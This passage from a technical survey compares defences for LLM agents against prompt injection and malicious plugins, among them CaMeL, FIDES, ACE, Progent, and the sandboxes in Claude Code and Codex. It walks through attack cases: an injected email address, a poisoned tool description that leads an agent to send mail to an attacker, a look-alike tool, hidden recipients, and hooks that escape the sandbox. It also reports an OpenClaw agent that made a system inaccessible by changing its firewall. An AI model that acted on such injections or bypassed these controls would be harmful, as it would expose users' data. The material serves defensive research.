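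- The **policies** are short functions that the interpreter runs before a tool call. A policy receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

An injection can still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only pass a value to the interpreter. It cannot send instructions to the privileged model.

### An email task with a corrupted address

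A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the accountant's address in an email thread about an audit and send the budget file there. An attacker has added a message to the thread, claiming that the accountant has a new address. The task could run like this:

1. The privileged model writes a program with four steps: fetch the thread, extract the accountant's address, open the budget file, and send the file to that address.
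2. The interpreter fetches the thread and labels it with its source.
3. The quarantined model reads the thread and returns the address from the attacker's message. The interpreter stores this address with the thread's label.
4. The interpreter opens the budget file, whose label lists the finance team and the real accountant as permitted readers.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy that lets a file go only to its permitted readers. The attacker's address is not among them, so the policy denies the call.

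The program called the right tools in the right order, so checking only the plan would have missed the attack. The attack still counts as control-flow hijacking as defined here, because the attacker changed an argument. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient or file name as examples of what CaMeL's checks should catch.

The policy works in this case because someone recorded who may read the file. If the label had allowed anyone to read it, the same policy would have approved the attacker's address.

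Some attacks change no argument that a policy could sensibly restrict. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe an agent that reviews scientific papers. A submitted paper contains a sentence claiming that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent gives it too high a score. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the paper, δ added text that has no bearing on the correct answer, and J the agent's decision. A secure agent would satisfy

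J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the paper with the text added. CaMeL does not enforce this condition. The agent has to read the paper in order to judge it, so the host can't simply keep the text away from the model that makes the judgement.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure there than tool filtering, spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after untrusted text. It calls the drop in completed tasks "comparatively modest". *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes another defence, reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters on AgentDojo. CaMeL's model has to write a whole program, which is usually longer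 than an ordinary tool request.

CaMeL did much worse on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, where it completed 0% of open-ended tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026), which cites this result, proposes a competing defence, but the result comes from the AgentDyn paper.

The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on data the agent finds along the way. Only 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks did, compared with about 43% in Slack and 44% in banking. A program written in advance can allow for a few possibilities, but no planner can write out the steps of "do what this email asks" without reading the email. Qu and colleagues see this as the main limitation of separating the planner from outside data. Letting the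 planner read that data would make the agent more useful but also let injections back in.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that keeps the ordinary loop, in which a model chooses one step at a time, but controls what that model reads. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both FIDES and CaMeL as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern.

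Each piece of data in FIDES has a trust label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a secrecy label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. With ⊔ for "combined with",

T ⊔ U = U, and {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary.

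When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also open the variable, but then its context becomes untrusted. FIDES enforces two main rules before a call:

- For a call with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, the choice of tool and all the arguments must be trusted.
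- Data may go only to recipients who are permitted to read it.

Developers can relax the trust rule for particular arguments. For a message, they can require a trusted recipient but allow the text to come from a web search. In the audit example, the recipient requirement would block the attacker's address even if anyone could read the budget file. But it would also block the accountant's real address, because the agent found it in the same untrusted thread.

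FIDES can handle some tasks in which the next step depends on untrusted data. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. The agent fetches the emails and stores their contents in a variable.
2. A quarantined model checks them for a meeting request. The host restricts its answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model opens that answer but not the emails.
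4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
5. The agent passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker could still get a false meeting onto the calendar. But a yes-or-no answer cannot contain an instruction, such as one to forward a file, so a policy can reasonably let the planner act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without the rules, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the rules, no attack succeeded against either agent. The table gives the share of user tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack:

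| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same rules. Its completion rate is 16 to 46 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Some of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other failures came from the model confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. A stronger model helped, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

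The perfect security score depends on the researchers' labels, which marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use. The score also excludes attacks that only alter text. If developers relax the trust rule for the text of a message, an injection could still make the agent send a colleague an empty summary of some emails. Requiring trusted text would prevent this, but it would also block accurate summaries of untrusted emails.

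### ACE: a plan made without seeing the tools

CaMeL and FIDES let the planning model read tool descriptions, but ACE, designed by Li, Mallick and colleagues, keeps them out of planning. The name stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, its three phases.

In the **abstract phase**, a model reads the user's request and invents the tools it would need, giving each one a name, a description, and types for its inputs and output. It then writes a program that uses these tools. For a request to summarise a document, the model might invent a DocumentLoader and a TextSummarizer and write a program that passes the DocumentLoader's output to the TextSummarizer. The program can include branches and some kinds of loop. Installed plugins can't influence the program because the model isn't told which plugins are installed.

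In the **concrete phase**, ACE looks for an installed tool to fill the place of each invented one:

1. It compares the descriptions by meaning and discards installed tools that are too different.
2. A second model decides, separately for each remaining pair, whether the installed tool can do the invented tool's job. It also translates between their arguments if the formats differ.
3. If several combinations of tools would work, ACE prefers one whose set of privileges is strictly smaller than another's. It breaks ties at random.
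4. It checks where data would go in the finished plan, before any tool runs.

ACE decides whether to include each plugin separately, which prevents a form of shadowing. In an attack that worked against IsolateGPT, the malicious plugin Quick Ride had a description instructing the planner to leave out its competitor, Metro Hail. ACE decides whether to include Metro Hail without considering Quick Ride's description, so the instruction has no effect.

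The data check uses labels such as "personal" and "financial", which the user assigns to the request and the tools. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the labels of the data going into a tool, and *f* the label for what that tool may receive. ACE requires

x₁ ⊔ … ⊔ xₙ ⊑ f,

meaning that the tool must have clearance for everything in the combined data. The tool's output then gets the label *f*, since the tool may have used anything it had access to. If a plan passes bank details to an email tool cleared only for personal data, ACE rejects it. The check also covers loops. A plan could send an empty variable in the first round, load bank details into it, and send those in the second. ACE works through the loop until the labels stop changing, which exposes the leak.

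In ACE's execution phase, each tool runs in a container with limited privileges. Tools can't contact one another directly. A trusted program passes data between them, checks that each value has the expected type, and stops any tool that uses too many resources. ACE never puts a tool's output into a model's prompt, so text in that output can't mislead the planner.

Li, Mallick and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues had used for IsolateGPT. The attacker's tool did not run in any of them. ACE also resisted the researchers' three attacks on IsolateGPT. But it completed only 75.2% of the users' requests with the best pair of models for planning and matching, and 47.2% when GPT-4o did both. Even the best pair matched the right tool in only 82.1% of cases. The planner invents tools without access to the list of installed ones, so sometimes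 no installed tool fits.

The security test counted an attack as successful only if the injected text caused another tool to run. It did not check whether ACE had chosen a malicious tool.

### A look-alike fare tool

ACE still has to select real tools, and it uses their descriptions to do so. Li, Cui and colleagues attacked this step in the ride-fare task. They installed a malicious tool called MetroHailFareLookup alongside the real Metro Hail tool:

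1. The user asks for a Metro Hail fare.
2. ACE's planner, which sees neither tool, invents one that estimates the fare between two places using Metro Hail.
3. In the concrete phase, ACE compares this invented description with the real ones. The malicious tool's description, which offers to fetch the Metro Hail fare for a given route, is the closer match.
4. ACE selects the malicious tool, which can return any fare it likes.

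ACE chose the malicious tool in every run, but Li, Cui and colleagues don't say how many runs they did. They used GPT-4o, while ACE got its best results with a different model for matching, so the rate might differ in that set-up. Changing the model would not remove the weakness, because an attacker could copy the honest tool's description word for word and have at least an equal chance of being selected.

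None of ACE's later checks would catch the false fare. It passes the type check, as it would in IsolateGPT. The tool receives only the route, which the real one also needs, and it doesn't need to break out of its container. The preference for fewer privileges could even favour the attacker, because a tool that makes up a fare doesn't need network access, whereas a real fare service probably does.

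ACE seems to force the attacker to replace a legitimate tool, as in the ToolHijacker attack, rather than add a helper tool. Its planner would not include a step for the false price parser that fooled IsolateGPT unless it generated one on its own, so a helper tool would usually not be in the plan.

As a possible defence, Li, Mallick and colleagues suggest that ACE could rank tools signed by trusted providers above the rest. That would help here, where the user has named the company, if the host can verify which tool belongs to it. ChatGPT had a similar problem in 2023, when it sent a request for the retailer Tira to another company's plugin.

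### What each design assumes about plugins

The designs give strong guarantees only under their own assumptions about plugins:

| Design | Tool descriptions | Tool code | Returned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Trusted, and the planner reads them | Trusted to do what it declares | Untrusted |
| FIDES | Trusted, and the planner reads them | Trusted in effect | Trusted or untrusted, depending on the source |
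| ACE | Untrusted, but used for matching | Untrusted, and confined to a container | Untrusted, and kept out of models' prompts |

Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully protecting an agent against injected instructions and forbidden data flows. They give it no credit for protecting against malicious tools, because CaMeL assumes that a tool does what its interface declares. FIDES has a similar limit, because Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted and that an attacker can only tamper with the data that tools fetch. Both guarantees therefore largely exclude malicious plugins, which can attack through their descriptions or their code.

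A tool's description can corrupt the plan. Li, Cui and colleagues point out that CaMeL's planner receives every tool's description, so it can write a malicious helper into the program. They infer this from CaMeL's design and did not test it. Tool poisoning could work similarly. The description of Invariant's addition tool included an instruction to send every email to a fixed address. If CaMeL's privileged model followed that instruction, it would write the attacker's address into the program, and the interpreter might well treat the address as trusted because it came from the trusted planner. A policy based on permitted readers could still block a confidential file, but an ordinary message might go through. FIDES labels the list of tools as trusted and public, so a poisoned description would not change the trust label of the planner's context.

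The tool's code runs after the checks. The postmark-mcp server added a hidden recipient after receiving a request to send an email, so CaMeL or FIDES would check only the visible recipient, approve it, and pass the message to the server. ACE's container would not necessarily stop the hidden copy either, since a tool that sends email needs access to a mail service.

ACE makes the fewest assumptions about plugins, but its guarantee also has limits. Li, Mallick and colleagues exclude attacks that escape from a container or learn about the host through side channels, such as timing. ACE also relies on users to label their data and can't detect leaks of unlabelled data. Most importantly, its guarantee covers the order of the steps and the flow of data between them, but not whether the tool chosen for a step is the one the user would have wanted or whether its answer is true.

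### Later versions and a different approach

Researchers have since tried to make CaMeL easier to verify or to apply it more widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which covers its use in companies, criticises the choice of Python for the plans because even the restricted version of Python has features that make it hard to establish in advance how information will flow, such as variables whose type can change during a run. The paper proposes a simpler language designed for security, with limited loops and explicit conditions.

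*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events. CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, whereas *CaMeLoT* aims to verify a plan before it runs. It also addresses liveness, the property that something required eventually happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL to systems in which several agents work together. It predicts that the defense will reduce task completion less as models get better at planning and writing code, much as FIDES improved with a stronger model.

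People will still have to write policies even as models improve. Qu and colleagues note that each new tool needs handwritten rules, which becomes impractical when users can install thousands of third-party skills. For example, a policy for an email tool has to identify which argument holds the recipient, and a general rule can't do that for an unfamiliar tool.

Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and colleagues, learns from an agent's past runs instead of using handwritten rules. It records which tools the agent called and where each argument came from. It compares each new action with these records, then checks sensitive arguments against values from trusted sources. If the action is still unclear, a language model checks whether it fits the user's request. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate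 runs.

This is more flexible than a fixed plan, but it does not provide the same firm guarantee, since about one in eighteen of those injections still got through. Agent-Sentry also relies on the tools' own code being trustworthy, so it would not have caught the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp.

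## Sandboxes and permission rules in deployed agents

CaMeL and FIDES check a tool call before it reaches the tool, so they have no control over what the tool's code does next. A sandbox can limit that code by restricting the files, network addresses and processes it can reach. The operating system or a runtime enforces these restrictions. Deployed coding agents combine sandboxes with permission rules, which decide whether a call may run.

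In Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox encloses the commands that the model requests. Local MCP servers normally run outside it.

### How Claude Code confines a command

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once the user turns it on, it applies to the model's shell commands and every process they start. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the operating system. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a process a restricted view of the computer. On Windows, commands run without a sandbox unless the user runs Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment.

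Suppose the model runs a project's tests, and one of the tests contains malicious code:

1. Claude Code starts the test command inside the sandbox.
2. The malicious test can read most files on the computer, including stored credentials, unless the user has listed them as off limits.
3. It can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.
4. If it tries to contact a server, the connection has to go through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the server's name with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty.
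5. If the domain is not on the list, the command waits for a decision. Depending on the settings, the decision comes from the user or from a second model that reviews the agent's actions.

The default settings allow broad read access to files, so preventing theft depends mostly on the network limit. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both network limits, to stop it from sending out the user's SSH keys if it is hijacked, and file limits, to stop it from escaping the sandbox and regaining network access.

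Users can also hide a credential from the commands that need it. Claude Code's masking feature gives the command a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved servers. A malicious script that reads the credential gets only the placeholder. The user has to list each credential and turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy read encrypted requests.

Some files inside the project folder stay read-only, including those from which Claude Code loads its settings, skills, hooks and MCP servers. A command that could edit these files could add a hook that later runs outside the sandbox. If one of these files doesn't exist, Claude Code on Linux puts an empty, read-only file in its place while a command runs.

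The sandbox is designed to let some commands run outside it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. In the ordinary manual mode, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But if the user has already written a rule that allows a program, such as the download tool curl, that rule also approves the retry without a prompt. A strict mode turns off these retries.

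Users can also permanently exempt particular commands from the sandbox. Anthropic warns against exempting anything that runs scripts from the project folder, since Claude could write a script and then run it with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has set it to exit instead.

### Codex's stricter defaults

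Codex starts with its sandbox on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands it runs on the user's computer have no network access by default and can write only to the current workspace. Codex asks for approval before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Within the workspace, Codex's settings folder and Git's version-control data are read-only.

On Linux, Codex adds seccomp, which filters the requests a program can make to the core of the operating system. Codex also has a sandbox for Windows.

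The cloud version of Codex starts with a setup phase that can download software and use stored secrets. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent runs offline unless the user enables internet access. An injection that the agent reads during the task therefore cannot expose those secrets, although it could still affect the code that the agent writes.

The table compares Claude Code and Codex running on a user's own computer, using documentation from October 2026 for Claude Code and mostly from June 2026 for Codex.

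| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On |
| Folders a command can write to | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Network, with the sandbox on | Each new domain needs a decision | Off |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows | None without WSL2 | Its own sandbox |
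| Skill's script, started as a shell command | Inside | Inside |
| Local MCP server | Outside | Outside |
| Hook | Outside | Skipped until the user trusts its definition |

The row on skills follows from the general rule that the sandbox covers commands and whatever they start.

### Plugins outside the boundary

Claude Code's local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access, even when the sandbox is on. Codex also executes calls to trusted MCP tools outside its sandbox, because these tools often need to connect to services such as databases or messaging systems. Whether a plugin is confined therefore depends as much on how it is packaged as on what it does. For example, a date formatter shipped as a script in a skill is subject to the sandbox, but the same code in a local MCP server could read the user's files and contact any address.

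Codex compensates for some of this by requiring the user to review each hook's definition before the hook runs. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that installing a plugin does not make its hooks trusted. Approval applies only to the version the user reviewed, so Codex skips a changed hook until the user approves it again. This would stop an update from silently adding a hook, as in the rug pull that Red Hat warned about for Claude Code plugins.

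However, Datadog Security Labs points out that the user approves only the definition, not the contents of the file it refers to. A definition might only tell Codex to run a certain script, and that script could change later. Datadog also found ways to run a project's code without declaring a hook. In its test of Codex, a project's MCP configuration started an attacker's program after the user had trusted the project but before they had typed anything. Claude Code's automatic use of Git led to a similar result. Neither route required a response from the model or approval for a shell command.

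Hooks can also serve as a defence, but OpenAI describes the Codex hook that checks calls before they run as a guardrail and not a complete boundary. It can intercept file edits and MCP calls, but it catches only simple shell commands, and the agent can often do the same work with another tool. In June 2026, Codex did not yet support hooks that make it ask the user about a call. If a hook tried to do this, Codex reported an error and let the call go ahead. A company that tested only whether its hook ran could wrongly believe it had a confirmation step.

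### OpenClaw's optional protections

OpenClaw gives its plugins a similar freedom with fewer checks. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trusted core surrounded by third-party plugins. The core loads plugins while the agent is running, without strictly verifying that nobody has altered them, and the agent has privileged access to the user's computer. OpenClaw has a sandbox and can check plugins' signatures, but users can turn both off. Deng and colleagues add that badly configured sandbox policies often let a restricted session reach sensitive tools on the computer.

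OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, as is Claude Code's, which starts switched off. The agents differ more in their other safeguards against plugins. Claude Code normally asks for approval before running a command that changes something, and Codex adds a review of hooks. Qu and colleagues note that OpenClaw's users install skills themselves, often without any central review.

Even a perfect sandbox would not prevent every attack on OpenClaw. In one demonstration by Deng and colleagues, a malicious skill replaced a legitimate function, so a harmless request produced output that the attacker controlled. The skill did not need to read a private file or contact a server to do this.

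### Faults in the sandbox itself

Anthropic's documentation records several faults that it has since fixed in Claude Code's sandbox:

| Affected versions | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.1.284 | The proxy checked a server's name, then connected to whatever address the name led to, even one on the user's own computer | The proxy refuses names that lead only to local addresses |
| Before 2.1.285 | A project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off | The user's setting takes precedence |
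| Before 2.1.285 | Any settings file could direct traffic to a different proxy, to which Claude Code's list of domains did not apply | Projects cannot do this if an administrator requires the sandbox or a network lock is on |

The last two flaws resemble those in Claude Code's trust dialog, because a project's files could override a decision that should have been the user's. The fix for the proxy setting is partial. A project can still choose the proxy unless an administrator's requirement or a network lock prevents it.

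Both companies also describe remaining weaknesses. Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the server name a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program might reach a server not on the list. Codex checks whether a name leads to a private address before it connects, but the name can lead to a different address by the time the connection is made. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and recommends additional network controls for users who expect such attacks.

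### Putting the whole agent in a container

One way to confine MCP servers and hooks is to put the entire agent behind the boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several options:

| Approach | What it encloses |
|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start |
| Sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process, with its MCP servers and hooks |
| Container | The development environment |
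| Virtual machine | A complete operating system |

The sandbox runtime, which is still in beta, applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to a whole program. Users can run Claude Code or a single MCP server in it. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from the rest of the computer, but it shares the computer's operating system kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates the program more strongly.

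A single sandbox around the agent and its plugins does not isolate the plugins from each other. A malicious MCP server in the same container as the agent could read the project's files and use any credential or network connection available there. Anthropic warns that every approach with network access can leak data that the agent can read. Running each server in its own container would prevent one server from reading another's files, but would require more setup.

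Where each plugin runs also needs checking. Docker, which makes container software, offers a product that runs agents in small virtual machines. One of the product's options for connecting an MCP server starts the server on the host, outside the virtual machine. A user who isolated the agent to contain its plugins could lose that protection by choosing this option.

A sandboxed agent can also leave behind code that later runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder, so users of the sandbox runtime have to allow those writes. A hijacked session could then save a hook there, which would run without restrictions if the user later started Claude Code outside the runtime. The runtime automatically blocks writes to some of the files that could be used this way, and Anthropic advises users to block the rest. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of blocked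 files at launch, so the list does not cover files that the agent creates afterwards.

WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run inside a special runtime, offers a narrower kind of confinement. A WebAssembly program can only call functions that the host has given it, so it cannot open a file or a network connection unless the host provides a way to do so. A date formatter, for example, could receive a date and return a date without the host giving it anything else.

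A WebAssembly program has only the kinds of access that someone grants it, whereas a program in an ordinary container expects a complete operating system, and someone has to take access away from it. However, many MCP servers are written in Python or JavaScript and rely on libraries that assume ordinary access to files and the network, so developers might have to rewrite parts of these servers to run them in WebAssembly.

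### Permission manifests

Any of these sandboxes needs a list of what the plugin may reach. A permission manifest is a file where a plugin's author lists the folders, network addresses and other resources the plugin needs. The user or an administrator approves the list, and the sandbox blocks everything else. Phone apps request access to the camera or contacts in much the same way. The settings file for Anthropic's sandbox runtime contains similar information, but the user has to write it.

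A plugin's declarations about itself are much more useful when they are enforced. Codex asks for approval of an MCP call when the tool is labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. But the plugin's author writes the labels, so a malicious author could label a harmful tool harmless and possibly avoid the prompt. The same lie in an enforced manifest would work against the attacker, because a formatter declared to need no file or network access would get neither.

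A malicious author can instead request more permissions than the plugin needs. A plugin presented as a document organiser with cloud backup has a plausible reason to read the user's documents and access the network. Once the user approves both, the sandbox allows the plugin to upload the documents. A manifest is most useful when the plugin's job is so narrow that an excessive request looks odd, such as a date formatter requesting read access to the home folder.

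### Tool integrity

Qu and colleagues propose a stricter requirement they call tool integrity. Every skill, plugin or script that takes part in an action must be "confined to its declared interface and documented behavior". It must not read unrelated files, contact undeclared addresses, change stored data outside its documented scope or run extra commands. The host has to enforce this while the component runs, so reviewing the code in advance is not enough.

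One way to write the requirement is with sets of effects. Let E(c, a) be everything that component *c* does when it runs with arguments *a*, and let D(c, a) be what its documentation says it will do. Tool integrity requires

E(c, a) ⊆ D(c, a).

A manifest enforces a weaker property than tool integrity. It lists the resources a component may use, and the sandbox blocks access to any others. A manifest would have allowed postmark-mcp to send its hidden copies of emails, because they used only the mail service, which the manifest would have listed. The copies still violated tool integrity because they were not part of the tool's documented behaviour.

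Enforcing the full requirement is difficult because documentation is usually prose. A program can compare a network address with a list, but it can't easily decide whether a hidden recipient is compatible with the sentence "sends an email". A plugin's author also writes its documentation, so a date formatter can list the user's recent emails as an argument and receive them without exceeding its declared interface.

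Qu and colleagues treat tool integrity as one of four properties that an agent needs. Another, instruction integrity, requires every action to trace back to an instruction from the real user. A poisoned description seems to fall under instruction integrity, because the harm comes from what the agent does after reading it. Qu and colleagues conclude that no existing system they examined provides all four properties. Several defences for OpenClaw combine sandboxes, scanners and injection filters, but their developers don't define what the combination should guarantee.

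### Rules on individual calls

The agent's own calls need different rules. Claude Code lets users allow a tool, block it, or require a permission prompt before it runs, and a rule can apply to only part of a command, such as the part that publishes code. Codex has similar rules for commands that run outside its sandbox. Both agents check these rules against the text of a command before running it. A sandbox restricts the running process, so it still applies if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

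Progent, a research system described by Qu and colleagues, extends this approach to agents' tools in general. A Progent policy, written in a small, purpose-built language, specifies which tool calls an agent may make and what values their arguments may have. The system checks each call against the policy. For example, a policy might let an agent read any calendar entry but create meetings only with people at the user's company. Even if an injected instruction persuades the model to request a meeting with an outsider, the system blocks the call.

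Progent's check is deterministic, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. This is an advantage over using a model to judge whether each call looks suspicious. But the guarantee covers only what the policy specifies. Unlike CaMeL, which uses labels, Progent does not generally track where a value came from. A policy can require that a recipient belong to a certain company, but the call still passes if an attacker substitutes another address at the same company.

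Qu and colleagues credit Progent with partial protection against injected instructions and firm protection for the data flows covered by a policy. They give it no credit for tool integrity, because Progent controls the tool call but not the code that the call starts. Their assessment is based on Progent's design, so it doesn't show how many attacks a typical policy would stop or how much useful work it would block.

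The knowledge needed to write a policy is split among several people. The plugin's author knows what each argument means but may be the attacker. The host's developer can write general rules but doesn't know what a particular user will ask for. The user knows the task but may not know how the tools work. For company agents, Microsoft recommends that administrators turn off the setting that makes all of an MCP server's tools available and enable only the ones the agent needs. This is a coarser measure, but it requires less of that knowledge.

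Rules that check each call separately can also miss a harmful combination of calls. Deng and colleagues describe an OpenClaw user who asked for a basic security check. No attacker was involved, but the agent changed the firewall and stopped services until the system became inaccessible. Each step could be justified by the one before it. A rule against firewall changes would have interrupted the sequence, but it would also have blocked a user who wanted the firewall changed.

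### The date formatter in a sandbox

The date formatter from the beginning shows how sandboxes and call rules fit together. Suppose the formatter now runs in a container with no access to private files or the network. Its description falsely claims that each conversion has to be confirmed by emailing the user's recent messages to a support address. The user asks the agent to format three delivery dates:

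1. The model reads the formatter's description along with the request.
2. It searches the mailbox with the email plugin, which is allowed to read the user's messages.
3. It calls the formatter, which returns the dates.
4. It asks the email plugin to send the messages to the support address, which belongs to the attacker.
5. The email plugin sends them, using the mail access that it needs for its normal work.

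The sandbox around the formatter held throughout. A sandbox around the email plugin would not have helped either, because sending email is that plugin's purpose. A rule on the call in step 4 could stop the attack, but each possible rule has a cost:

| Rule | Effect on the attack | Legitimate use affected |
|---|---|---|
| No email tools during date formatting | Blocks the search and the message | "Format these dates and email them to Maria" |
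| Send only to existing contacts | Blocks the message unless the attacker is a contact | A first message to a new client |
| Send only to addresses in the user's request | Blocks the message | "Send the dates to my accountant", if the agent has to look up the address |
| Ask before every email | Blocks the message if the user notices the address | Every email needs a decision |

The rule about addresses in the user's request fits this attack best. It does not depend on a contact list, and the attacker cannot satisfy it without changing what the user typed. Its main drawback is that the agent can no longer find an address on its own. A host could reduce this drawback by sending freely to addresses in the request and asking the user about any others, such as the accountant's.

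In the original version of the attack, the description led the agent to copy the emails into an optional argument of the formatter. The container does help against this version, because the formatter receives the emails but has no network connection. The attacker would still need to get the agent to send them out with another tool. If the formatter runs on a remote server, however, the attacker has the emails as soon as the call arrives.

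A simple rule could prevent that version. The optional argument is supposed to hold the user's regional settings, so a policy could accept only a short list of country and language codes, which the text of an email would never match. Restricting email recipients is much harder because the number of legitimate addresses is almost unlimited.

### How sandboxing changes approval prompts

The table's remaining option, asking the user, depends on how carefully people read the prompts. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and OpenAI's *Sandbox* both present the sandbox as a remedy for approval fatigue, because the agent can run routine commands without asking. Neither document reports how many requests users accept or how many prompts a sandbox removes, so both support the claim only by describing how the products work.

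In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt because the sandbox limits the damage they can do. Exceptions include commands that would delete critical folders. Suppose an agent edits code, runs tests twenty times and downloads one package. If every command required approval, the user could face more than twenty prompts. With the sandbox, there might be only one, for access to the package server.

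When an agent prompts the user less often, each decision can matter more. A user who approves a domain may be thinking of a single download, but if they choose not to be asked again, Claude Code remembers the choice in future sessions. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can give an attacker a way to send data out.

Both companies also let a model answer some approval prompts for the user. Codex can send requests to a reviewer agent, which checks for data theft, attempts to obtain credentials, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. The reviewer refuses requests that it rates as critical, and if the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. But it reviews only actions that already need approval, so an MCP call that avoids the prompt because of a false label would avoid the reviewer too. OpenAI uses automatic review for its own work with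 Codex, along with network rules that allow expected destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

Sandboxing removes few approval prompts for plugins, because auto-allow applies to shell commands but not to MCP tools. The request to email the user's messages to a support address would still need its own approval, if the host asks at all. The user may be more likely to read the address if sandboxing has spared them from approving twenty test runs just before.
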